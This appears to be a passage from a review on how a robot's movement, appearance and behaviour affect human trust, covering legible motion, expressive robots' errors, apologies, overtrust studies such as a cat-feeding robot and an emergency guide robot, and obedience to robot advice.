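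Later experiments suggest that smoothness may matter mainly to people who only watch the robot. *Human-Robot Trust* (2013), another thesis, describes further work by Van den Brule and colleagues, who found that smoothness affected trust when participants watched videos but not when they used virtual reality. The thesis tested whether task length could explain the difference. Participants and a virtual robot picked brown balls off a conveyor belt, and participants could prevent a penalty by correcting the robot's mistakes. Trust did not differ significantly across the experiment's four conditions.

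People who work with a robot see more of its performance than people who watch a short video, so the difference would fit the earlier suggestion that looks matter less to people who have better evidence. *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* also found that people's impressions of a robot can depend on whether they interact with it or only watch it, and on whether the setting is real or simulated. But *Human-Robot Trust* offers other explanations, such as the mental effort of the task, and considers it plausible that smoothness has no effect on trust.

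In *Robot Pressure*, Stanton and Stevens (2014) tested whether a robot's lifelike movement affects people's decisions. Fifty-nine students played a computerized shell game alongside a Nao robot, which sometimes disagreed with them and suggested another answer. For some participants, the robot swayed slightly as if it were breathing, and for some, its head seemed to follow the moving cups. Neither movement made people more likely to switch to the robot's answer. The experiment was a poor test of the head movement, because many participants were watching the screen and didn't notice it. Many did notice the breathing, but it still had no effect.

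Participants accepted the robot's advice on 16% of the game's easiest trials and 32% of the hardest. When the robot looked at them while it waited for their answer, they answered 0.6 seconds sooner on average, and were more likely to take its advice on the hardest trials but less likely on the others.

### Showing where a movement is going

Movement can also give people accurate information, such as which object a robot is about to pick up. Researchers call a movement predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can tell early on what it is.

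Pagliarani and colleagues define both mathematically. Predictability is

(1/*N*) × log P(whole movement | goal)

where *N* is the number of time steps in the movement. Legibility is

∫ *w*(*t*) × P(goal | movement up to time *t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *w*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *w*(*t*) shrinks over time, so a movement gets a higher score if it reveals its goal early.

The second formula requires a model of how people guess goals. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, assume that people expect robots to move efficiently. In their model,

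P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−*C* − *V*now) ÷ exp(−*V*start)

where *C* is the cost of the movement so far, *V*now is the lowest possible cost of finishing from the current position, and *V*start is the lowest possible cost of reaching the goal from the start. *C* is the same for every goal, so an observer who considers all the goals equally likely to begin with will favor the one that the movement has brought closest to completion.

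Suppose a robot's hand starts 40 centimeters in front of a row with two cups, one 10 centimeters to the left and the other 10 centimeters to the right, and reaches for the right cup. Dragan and colleagues base the penalty for a movement on squared speed, but this example uses distance to simplify the arithmetic, with a penalty of 1 unit for every 5 centimeters. Both cups are 41.2 centimeters from the hand at the start. Halfway along a straight reach, the right cup is 20.6 centimeters away and the left cup is 25 centimeters away. The difference of 4.4 centimeters is 0.88 units, so the right cup is exp(0.88) ≈ 2.4 times as likely as the left one to be the target, a probability of 71%.

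Suppose the hand swings out to the right instead. It is 10 centimeters to the right after moving 10 centimeters forward, and 12 centimeters to the right at both 20 and 30 centimeters.

| Distance moved forward | Probability of the right cup, straight reach | Probability of the right cup, curved reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 58% | 77% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 87% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 94% |

If these three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight reach has a legibility of 0.67 and the curved one 0.83. But exaggerating the movement has also made it less predictable. The curved reach is 3.3 centimeters longer, so an observer who already knew the goal would consider it only about half as likely as the straight one (exp(−3.3/5) ≈ 0.52).

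Legibility could help a supervisor intervene in time. Suppose the order was for the left cup, and the supervisor wants to be 75% sure the robot is making a mistake before stopping it. They could act within the first 10 centimeters of the curved reach, but with the straight reach they would have to wait until the hand was more than halfway to its target.

The model depends on people sharing the robot's idea of efficiency. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest estimating people's expectations from the movements people demonstrate and from when they step in to correct a robot.

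Dragan and colleagues tested legible motion with 18 people who filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four colored cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Everyone experienced three types of movement: predictable, legible and "functional". Functional movement reached the cup without hitting anything but could twist and turn on the way. The robot delivered the correct cup in the same time with all three.

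Participants worked better with predictable movement than with functional movement, and better still with legible movement. Nguyen and colleagues report that legible movement cut the time people took to infer the robot's goal by 33% but didn't make them feel safer, though they don't specify which other movement they compared it with. Knowing which cup a robot is reaching for doesn't tell people how hard its arm could hit them, which may be why they didn't feel safer.

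Some participants thought the robot making the functional movement was searching for something or trying to deceive them. In fact, its software had found a path by trying random positions until one connected to the cup. The researchers had also generated several such paths and picked the least legible, so the experiment shows a bad case of functional motion rather than a typical one.

Participants also rated the legible movement as more predictable, although it departed further from the efficient path. In a follow-up where participants didn't need to guess the robot's goal, they rated the predictable movement as more predictable, as the definition implies. People may therefore call a robot predictable when they mean that it was easy to work with, and a supervisor who does so may not be able to say in advance what the robot will do.

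### Body language compared with text, sound and lights

Cohen and colleagues compared body language with more explicit signals in an online study of Spot. They showed 210 people videos of about ten seconds each, in which the robot turned, started moving, passed a pedestrian or met one at a crosswalk. In some videos, the robot leaned or pointed its arm to show where it would turn, or bowed, crouched or sat to show that it would give way. (In the corridor experiment, one person who met a crouching Spot thought it was about to pounce.) Other videos used lights, a voice, or text such as "TURNING LEFT" on a screen attached to the robot. The robot followed the same path in every version of a scene.

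After each video, participants chose the robot's next action from six options. They also rated their confidence and how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people, both on seven-point scales.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body language | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Voice | 82% |
| Text | 88% |

People who saw no signal did no better than chance, which is about 17% with six options, yet they were fairly sure of their predictions. Body language made them right about three times as often, but their confidence fell slightly, from 4.7 to 4.2.

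Trust ratings averaged about 4.5 without a signal and just over 5 with text or a voice, and the differences weren't statistically significant. People trusted a robot about as much whether or not they could tell what it would do next. This should concern anyone who uses trust ratings to decide whether bystanders are ready to share a pavement with a robot, because a person who can't tell which way it will turn may step into its path.

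Unsurprisingly, the explicit signals did best, since text announcing a left turn gives viewers the answer. The videos also showed the screen larger than it would look in real life. On a real street, some people wouldn't be able to see or read the text, and traffic noise could drown out the voice. Body language needs no screen and works from most angles. The researchers also hadn't optimized the robot's movements for legibility, so more legible ones might narrow the gap.

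Participants' trust fell only slightly when the robot's signals conflicted, for example when it leaned left while its screen showed a right turn. But a robot that contradicts itself about its next move probably has a fault, and a supervisor should take that more seriously than these participants did.

### What a fluent walk is evidence of

Few experiments have tested how a robot's style of walking affects trust. Baxter stood in one place, the Nao sat on a box, and Van den Brule's shaky robot trembled as it gestured and picked up cards. Hashimoto and colleagues changed Spot's gait and posture together and asked people how safe they felt. Cohen and colleagues say relatively few studies have isolated a legged robot's gait or posture even as a signal of where it will go next. People might plausibly trust a humanoid more if it walks like a person, but there is little direct evidence for this.

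Whether they would be right to do so depends on how developers build the robot. Humanoids often use different software for thinking and moving. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of Helix, a control system in which one part reasons slowly, another turns what the robot sees into movement 200 times a second, and a third controls the joints about a thousand times a second. The fast parts have to run on the robot because a delayed correction can make the robot fall, but planning tolerates delay and can run on a computer elsewhere.

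Developers can also train the software for walking separately and put it in very different robots. In one project that Nguyen and colleagues describe, XHugWBC, a single controller operated seven physical humanoids without extra training for each one. Another, H-Zero, learned a stable walk for an unfamiliar humanoid after 30 minutes of additional training, although the physical robot drifted and jittered at first. Two robots that share such a controller may walk equally well even if only one makes sound decisions about what to pick up.

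A robot's hand skills can also come from a different source than its walk. In several recent remote-control systems, a person guides the robot's movements while its own software keeps it balanced. The robot may therefore stand and walk steadily by itself but depend on its operator to fold a shirt. One of these systems, OmniH2O, uses the same software to carry out commands from a virtual-reality headset, a camera or the language model GPT-4o. Control could therefore pass from a skilled person to a language model without changing how the robot walks. A steady stance doesn't show that anyone is in control, because a humanoid has to keep its balance even when it loses its connection.

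A fluent walk is good evidence of balance, and someone who sees a robot stumble has reason to stand farther away. Movement can reveal other problems too. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that perception failures and abrupt changes of plan can make a robot's motion look unpredictable. They list smoothness, hesitation and recovery among the cues that should match a robot's real competence. Hesitation is especially hard to interpret, since a pause may mean that the robot is being careful, giving way, changing its plan or failing.

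When most robots walk well, a supervisor can learn more from a bad walk than from a good one. Suppose 80 of the 100 robots in a fleet make sound decisions. Of those 80, 90% walk smoothly, compared with 60% of the other 20.

| Walk | Robots with sound decisions | Robots with poor decisions | Chance that decisions are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| Jerky | 8 | 8 | 50% |

Before seeing a robot move, the supervisor should put the chance that its decisions are sound at 80%. A smooth walk raises that to only 86%, while a jerky walk lowers it to 50%. If the company then installs the same walking software in the whole fleet, 95% of the robots walk smoothly whether or not their decisions are sound, so the supervisor should stay at 80% however the robot walks.

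## Does the effect of appearance last?

Most of the experiments so far measured people's reactions during or soon after their first meeting with a robot, so they don't show whether those reactions would last. A supervisor who has worked beside a robot for a year knows far more about it than these participants did, and may react differently.

Three answers are plausible. People may stop caring what a robot looks like once they have seen it succeed and fail many times. A human-like form may make trust fall less after errors, because people forgive the robot as they would a colleague. Or it may raise expectations, so errors disappoint people more.

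If trust falls further after a failure by a human-like robot than by a plain one, that is weak evidence that high expectations backfire, because ordinary learning can produce the same pattern. Suppose one person expects a humanoid to succeed in 95% of deliveries, another expects a box on wheels to succeed in 75%, and each gives that expectation as much weight as ten deliveries they had watched. If each person then sees one failure, the estimate for the humanoid falls to 9.5/11, or 86%, and the estimate for the box falls to 7.5/11, or 68%. The humanoid loses more trust (9 points against 7) even though both people reasoned in the same way, and it is still the more trusted robot. It would be stronger evidence if people ended up trusting the human-like robot less than the plain one.

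### An expressive Pepper that makes mistakes

In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they published in *Science Robotics*. Fifty men talked with the humanoid robot Pepper, which made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of them, and said the same things to the other half while staying motionless. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script.

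In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, each session lasted about two and a half hours and had three rounds. In every round, the participant chatted with Pepper for four minutes, chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticized the ranking, and the researchers counted how often the participant changed his decision to match its suggestion. Pepper gave sensible reasons in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the participant to repeat himself and defended its choices illogically.

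Trust dropped sharply for both versions of Pepper, and the robot's influence on decisions fell by more than half. The published accounts differ on whether expressiveness made the drop in trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further with the expressive robot. But Drexel University describes a sharp drop for both alike, and Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. With about 25 men in each group, the experiment had less than a 40% chance of detecting a moderate difference between the groups (0.47 standard deviations).

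The clearer difference was in the men's brains. A sensor on the forehead recorded activity in two regions, one that monitors uncertainty and broken expectations and another that helps people work out what others intend. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in both regions and became more closely coordinated between them. This pattern didn't appear with the motionless robot. In the expressive group, closer coordination predicted higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. These links came from exploratory analyses, so they don't show that each step caused the next.

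The researchers think the men treated the expressive robot's mistakes as social offenses and the motionless robot's as technical faults. That is plausible, but all the mistakes were social, and a robot dropping a box might not produce the same brain response. The expressive Pepper also contradicted itself by nodding as though it were listening and then asking the man to repeat himself. This may have confused him without making him feel let down by a partner.

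The oxytocin evidence is inconclusive. The hormone is best known for its role in bonding, but stress also raises it, and so can an unfamiliar laboratory, as *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* points out. In that study, oxytocin fell in people who interacted with PARO, a robot seal, and those with the lowest levels were the most willing to meet it again. In both experiments, then, lower oxytocin went with a better experience, as it would if the hormone reflected stress. A robot that interrupts people and argues badly could stress them whether or not they feel betrayed.

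Men who lost more trust in the expressive robot also took less of its advice, but the link between trust and behavior was weaker with the motionless robot. This may be the most useful result for a supervisor. If it holds for other robots, a questionnaire will predict how people act around an expressive robot better than how they act around a plain one.

The experiment can't show whether either group's trust ended up too high or too low. Pepper's advice was worse in the last round, so following it less was sensible, and some men may have rejected a bad argument without changing their opinion of the robot. The faulty round always came last, so boredom may explain part of the drop. Because everyone saw the same body, the results concern expressive behavior and not shape.

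### Do people forgive human-like machines?

Ayaz and colleagues say designers commonly assume that lifelike, expressive robots earn extra trust, which protects their reputation when they make mistakes. The best-known support for this is *Almost human* (2016), an earlier paper that shares an author with theirs. De Visser and colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an animated character or a person, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, especially when people had more reason to be uncertain. The difference mostly disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might. All the advisers appeared on a screen, so the experiments don't show whether a robot's body has the same effect.

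When trust falls more slowly after errors, it can become more or less accurate. If a dependable robot drops one box in a thousand, a forgiving supervisor avoids overreacting. But the advisers in *Almost human* were getting worse, so people who kept trusting them were slow to respond to a real decline, unless the people who got the same advice from the computer were overreacting. The human-like adviser may have lowered what Lee and See call the temporal specificity of trust, meaning how closely trust follows changes in reliability over time.

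People might forgive a robot because they feel attached to it and its errors don't affect the attachment. The experiment by Manor and colleagues seems to fit this idea, since the robot's performance changed cognitive but not affective trust. Thirty students solved 12 visual puzzles next to a small robot that resembled a desk lamp. The robot got all 12 right for one group and only four right for another, and it gave no answers to a third group. Afterward, seven of the ten students who had seen the competent robot said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten who had seen the incompetent robot. But only one of the 30 students said they would trust the robot to be there for them and support them.

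Affective trust was so low in every group that it had almost no room to fall. The study therefore can't show whether an emotional bond survives errors. In an earlier study, Manor and colleagues found that attentive gestures from the same robot made people feel closer to it. The gestures also raised cognitive trust, and participants explained that an attentive robot was probably also capable. This could lead to overtrust, since a robot can gesture attentively even if it is bad at puzzles.

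### Apologies and second chances

A robot can also try to win back trust by expressing regret. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a speaker and a small screen showing a dog-like face. In one task, participants built a wall from foam bricks and asked the robot to fetch the ones they were missing. In the other, they sent it to count the bricks left in storage. The robot succeeded at each task once and showed a glad face. It then failed, showed a sad one, apologized and asked for a second chance.

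Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100. After reading a description of the robot but before meeting it, they gave an average rating of 65.3.

| When participants rated their trust | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the robot apologized, participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. However, the study had no silent or faceless robot for comparison, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the shock of the failure wore off.

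Ratings also recovered unevenly. In the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication rose from the mid-60s after the failure to the high 70s after the apology, while ratings of its competence and consistency rose from the low 50s to the low 60s. The higher warmth ratings are reasonable because the robot had just communicated politely, but the higher competence ratings are harder to justify, since the apology included no evidence that the robot would do better next time.

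Unlike most trust questionnaires, this one gave participants the percentages its answers stood for. Someone who agreed that the robot was reliable was estimating that it would be reliable 61–80% of the time. A larger study could compare such answers with the robot's success rate, but this robot had made only two trips to fetch bricks, one of them correctly, and two trips are too few to judge how much trust it deserved.

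After one failure, 90% of participants said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, but only 63% said so after two. The five participants with the most positive prior views of robots lost relatively little trust after a failure. The five with the most negative views lost more, and in the fetching task they trusted the robot even less after it apologized. Ten people are too few to generalize from, but the pattern suggests that people who already like robots lose less trust when one fails, rather than more.

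### How quickly experience could take over

The averaging rule from the humanoid and box example also shows how long a first impression might last. Suppose both robots actually succeed 80% of the time and both people learn the result of every delivery.

| Deliveries seen | Estimate for the humanoid | Estimate for the box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 75% | 20 points |
| 10 | 87.5% | 77.5% | 10 points |
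| 40 | 83% | 79% | 4 points |
| 90 | 81.5% | 79.5% | 2 points |

In this example, appearance hardly matters after 90 deliveries. Under the averaging rule, the order of successes and failures makes no difference, but real people seem to give early evidence extra weight. Manor and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and Howard in which robots that did well at the start kept people's trust, while early errors caused a lasting drop.

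The table also assumes that people find out what the robot did, but supervisors who trust a robot may not find out. At the prices used earlier, checking is worthwhile for any robot less than 90% reliable. A supervisor who expects the box to be 75% reliable therefore checks every delivery and soon has an accurate estimate. One who expects the humanoid to be 95% reliable doesn't check it, and can keep that estimate for a long time if customers report faults only weeks later.

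The opposite is true for people who can refuse to use a robot. A patient who accepts a robot's help will discover its faults, but one who finds it repulsive and sends it away will never learn that it works well. An impressive appearance may therefore mislead supervisors the longest, while an off-putting one may mislead users the longest.

### The cat-feeding robot

*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) tested how trust changes when a robot works well for a long time and then fails. In the study, 110 participants imagined being on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, they could take a trip, which meant looking at jungle pictures and reading interesting facts, or drive to a village to call and check that the cat had eaten, which meant watching a dull video of a car ride. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed to feed the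 cat for three days in a row in the fourth. The cat died if the participant took a trip on all three of those days.

| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Calls during the week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

As trust rose, people checked less, and 64 of the 110 cats died. Under the scenario's rules, the cat could survive for two and a half days without food, so a call every other day would always have caught the fault in time and left half the days free for trips. Participants called at close to that rate in the first week, but less often after that.

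Before the trip, each participant had also watched a video of the robot preparing food successfully or badly and read either good or bad customer reviews. These gave people a first impression without changing how the robot performed. The good video produced much higher trust than the bad one at first (6.5 against 3.5), but the gap shrank to 0.8 points after a week and was 0.9 points in week 3. The gap between good and bad reviews started smaller and was no longer statistically significant after a week. Neither the video nor the reviews significantly affected how often people called or how many cats died. If looks work the same way, most of their effect on trust should fade fairly quickly with experience.

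The reviews also provide some of the best evidence that high expectations can backfire. After the robot failed, people who had read good reviews trusted it less than people who had read bad ones (2.98 against 3.87). Ordinary learning could explain why their trust fell further, but not why it ended up lower. However, this was one of many comparisons, the good video had no such effect, and a glowing review sets expectations more explicitly than a robot's face does.

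Because the cat was imaginary and the dull video was real, some participants may have taken a risk they wouldn't have taken with their own pet. On average, though, participants said they had behaved much as they would in real life. The cat died less often among pet owners (51%) than among other participants (63%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why uneventful use creates overtrust

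Ullrich and colleagues argue that overtrust normally develops when people use a technology that usually works. Engineers design a robot for common situations, so most uses succeed, and each success adds a little trust. Failures are too rare to reduce that trust, so people eventually trust the robot to do more than it can. They then start using it in harder conditions, where it is more likely to fail. The study didn't vary the robot's appearance, but people can trust a machine without a face, such as a cat feeder.

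A record without faults is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. Suppose a feeder is equally likely to be one that works on 95% of days or one that works on 99%. The worse feeder has a 34% chance of going 21 days without a fault (0.95²¹), and the better one has an 81% chance (0.99²¹). After 21 days without a fault, the probability that it is the better feeder is therefore only about 70% (0.81/(0.81 + 0.34)). It would take 72 days without a fault to be 95% sure.

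The participants in the cat study had even less evidence than that. They had to call to learn whether the robot had fed the cat that day, and they called about eight times on average in the first three weeks. After eight successful feedings, the probability that the robot is the better feeder is only 58%. Yet their trust kept rising as they collected less information, perhaps because they counted every day without bad news as a good day.

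This calculation treats each day as independent, which understates the risk of repeated failures. A jammed feeder stays jammed, so one fault can easily cause three missed meals. A bad software update or a worn joint also persists, and months of good service beforehand don't make the fault any less likely to continue.

The way people look for evidence makes the problem worse. Ullrich and colleagues compare it to a puzzle with four cards, which show A, D, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only those could break the rule, but only about 4% of people get it right. Most choose A and 4, though turning over the 4 can't disprove the rule. A supervisor who spot-checks a robot on easy jobs makes a similar mistake. Checking it on one hard job, such as carrying a heavy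 box across a wet floor, would reveal more about where the robot stops being reliable.

People also have a reason to trust the robot when trusting it is convenient. Someone who wants to go on safari can either give up the trip or decide that the robot is dependable, and the second is more pleasant. A supervisor with too many robots to watch is under similar pressure.

### Novelty

The novelty of a first meeting with a robot may hide the effects of its design. *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* compared people who worked with a Pepper robot that talked to itself aloud about what it was doing with people whose Pepper didn't. The self-talk made the robot seem more alive and intelligent, but trust rose by the end in both groups. None of the participants had met Pepper before, and the researchers suspect that the excitement of a first encounter may have hidden the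 self-talk's effect on trust. If so, a design feature that seems not to matter on the first day might matter later.

Other reactions to a robot's appearance fade. In the experiment with the machine-like Robovie R2 and the lifelike Geminoid HI-2, repeated interaction made both robots seem less eerie. This is one of the few studies to vary a robot's appearance and measure people's reactions more than once, but it measured liking and eeriness, not trust.

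None of the experiments in this section followed real use over weeks or months, which would be more informative. The men who met Pepper spent about two and a half hours with it, and participants in the cat study only imagined its four weeks. These experiments therefore don't show whether people would eventually trust a humanoid and a box on wheels equally if both had the same record.

How soon that could happen would depend on how often people see the robot work. A warehouse supervisor who checks every delivery might see 90 results in a morning, while a home user who asks a robot for one thing a day would need three months to see as many.

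## Does form change how people monitor, obey and stop robots?

Trust ratings are weak evidence of how people will act, so researchers studying whether a robot's form affects oversight have to watch what people do when a robot gives them an instruction, disagrees with them or needs to be switched off. Some of the best-known experiments of this kind used only one robot, so they can show that people relied on it too much, but not that its appearance was the reason.

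### Following a robot out of a fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had already failed. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers asked 42 volunteers, most of them college students, to follow a brightly colored robot to a conference room. The robot was labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

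While the volunteers sat in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, which now glowed with red LEDs and had white arms to point with. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building rather than the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

The volunteers followed the robot no matter how badly it had guided them earlier. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture. *Humans vs. Robots* (Merwin, Hammack and colleagues, 2026) uses the experiment as an example of reliance without trust, because people could call the robot a bad guide and still go where it pointed.

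Going where the robot pointed may have been reasonable. The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come in by, so some of them might have headed for the back of the building anyway. A comparison group that met the same smoke without a robot would show how many. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also considered whether the volunteers knew they weren't in real danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment.

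The experiment can't show whether the robot's form mattered, because it used only one design. The label on the robot's side may have had more influence than its shape, since people could see from it that the robot was built for this situation. A plain trolley with the same label might have had the same effect. The emergency probably mattered too. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

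Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, found a similar gap between opinion and behavior with a home companion robot. Participants met either a working robot or a faulty one, which then made unusual requests. The faults significantly lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but seemed to have little effect on whether they did as it asked. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots*, report that participants carried out most of the requests, including some that damaged property or leaked information. Whether they complied did depend on the kind of request, for example whether its effects could be undone.

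The robot's faults may have been the wrong basis for deciding whether to comply, because a request to damage someone's property is a bad one even from a robot that has never malfunctioned. People who complied may have assumed that the researchers had approved the request, in which case they were trusting the researchers more than the robot. Salem and colleagues varied the robot's performance but not its form, so this experiment can't show whether a robot's appearance affects obedience either.

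Aroyo and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a very human-like robot got people to obey morally questionable requests that broke rules set beforehand. This would be evidence against human-like bodies only if people had obeyed a plainer robot less.

### Obeying a humanoid, a disc and a person

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) compared coaches with different bodies. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles while getting feedback from a person, a small humanoid Nao, or a Roomba with a plastic shell and a camera on top. On a 100-point index of human-like appearance, the Nao scores about 46 and the modified Roomba less than 1. Both robots used the same synthetic voice and script.

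The researchers wanted to know how long people would keep practicing after they first asked to stop. Participants believed they were practicing for a test and could move on to it whenever they felt ready, but there was no test. The first four times they tried to move on, the coach urged them to keep practicing, and by the fourth it was calling more practice "absolutely essential".

| Coach | Extra practice | Extra images searched |
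|---|---|---|
| Person | 21.5 minutes | 86 |
| Nao | 9.6 minutes | 28 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 32 |

People practiced more than twice as long for the human coach as for either robot, but they practiced no more for the humanoid than for the disc. The experiment had only 20 people for each type of coach, and judging by the spread of the results, the true difference between the two robots could be more than four minutes in either direction. Participants also practiced longer with a coach in the room than with one on live video (15.6 minutes against 11.7), though that difference was borderline.

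It is hard to say whether the participants who obeyed a robot were overtrusting it. Their screens showed passing scores, which the researchers had made up, so the robot's advice to keep practicing seemed to be wasting their time. But earlier research had found that people need several hundred images to master this task, and participants had seen about 23 when they first asked to move on. More practice was probably good advice, although the robots gave it to everyone, however well they were doing.

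### Taking advice on whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people worthless advice from a robot. Participants played armed-drone operators. On each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, some with an enemy symbol and some with a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

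The robot agreed with participants on half of the trials and disagreed on the rest, regardless of the right answer. It had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants did not learn during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

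In the first experiment, 135 students worked with a life-size humanoid, either in the room or projected onto a screen. They changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and whether it was in the room or projected made no detectable difference. In the second, 423 American adults took part online, each seeing one of three robots on screen.

| Robot | How it responded to people's choices | Identifications changed when it disagreed |
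|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Speech, facial expressions and gestures | 67.9% |
| Device with cameras | The same speech | 68.9% |
| Device with cameras | Text only | 65.1% |

When a robot agreed with them, participants changed their answer only 2.2% of the time. Disagreement raised that rate by about 65 percentage points, while replacing the least human-like robot with the most human-like one raised it by less than 3 points. Among these participants, improving the robot's advice would prevent far more bad decisions than changing its body.

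The small difference probably didn't come from the body, because the humanoid and the talking device said the same things and the device was slightly more persuasive. Talking may have helped a little, since both were more persuasive than the device that used text. However, this wasn't a very strong test of the body's effect, because participants hardly saw the humanoid as more human. They rated its human-likeness 2.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the talking device and 2.3 for the text device. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a human-like body might matter more in social tasks, such as judging what a stranger intends, than in recognizing images, which seems like a job for a machine.

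Trusting the robot made participants less accurate. The online group's first answers were right 65.0% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 41.3% of the time. Including the trials on which it agreed, their final accuracy was about 53%, barely better than tossing a coin. The students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% when the robot disagreed, or to about 63% overall.

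This was overtrust by any definition, but the participants' reasoning may have been sound. Suppose a person is right 65% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time. With only two possible answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The person is right and the robot wrong with probability 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13, and the reverse has probability 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28. The person should therefore expect the robot to be right in 0.28 / (0.13 + 0.28), or 68%, of disagreements, and should switch to its answer. The same reasoning applies whenever people believe the robot is more accurate than they are. Participants did believe this, rating the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9.

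They wrongly believed that the robot was good at the task, and they had almost no way to find out otherwise. A robot that was right 80% of the time would have disagreed with such a person on about five of the 12 trials, and the random robot disagreed on six. A supervisor who never learns how decisions turned out has much the same problem, whatever the robot looks like.

Participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it than those who switched (an average of 67 out of 100, against 50). Participants were also less likely to switch if they had first identified the target as civilian, so the robot was less likely to persuade them to attack than to persuade them not to. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they see a recommendation might reduce overtrust. But their participants had already given an answer before the robot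 spoke, and they still changed most of the answers it disputed.

People seem to trust a robot less when it contradicts something they can see. In *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022), 118 psychology students went through a virtual city with a robot they never saw. At each of 24 stops, they looked at the street for about 20 seconds, then read the robot's verdict on whether it was safe. Some streets had new buildings and calm people, while others had broken windows, abandoned packages and people making angry gestures. Average trust was around 4 out of 5 when the verdict matched the scene and about 2.5 when it didn't.

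These students could look at the scene again up to three times, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol that flashed past in under a second. People with little evidence of their own have more reason to defer to the robot. But Lin and colleagues measured only ratings, including how likely participants were to act on the robot's recommendations. With trust at 2.5 out of 5, many participants might still have followed those recommendations if forced to choose.

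The drop in trust may not have been an improvement, either. Broken windows are poor evidence of a bomb, and a robot with chemical sensors is most useful on a street that looks safe but isn't. Someone who discounts its warning because the buildings are new may be trusting it too little. Participants trusted such a warning more when the robot said it came from physical measurements than when the robot said it came from reading people's emotions. The study had no correct answers to compare with their ratings, so it can't show whose level of trust was right.

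### Watching a robot's face and hands

Form can also affect oversight by changing where people look. Rethink Robotics gave its industrial robots Baxter and Sawyer eyes on a screen, partly to make people more comfortable around them. Onnasch and Hildebrandt gave an industrial arm a face with decorative eyes, which didn't move in a way that corresponded to what the arm was doing. The face attracted attention without raising trust, and eyes like these can distract people from their work. But gaze can help when it conveys information. In a map-drawing task studied by Skantze and colleagues, a robot's supportive gaze improved people's performance.

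A robot's face can draw a supervisor's attention away from the parts that need monitoring. Suppose a supervisor spends 30 seconds of each minute watching an arm's gripper, which could drop a part or trap someone's hand. If the manufacturer adds a face that takes up 10 of those seconds, the supervisor watches the gripper for only 20, but an eye tracker will still record 30 seconds of attention to the robot.

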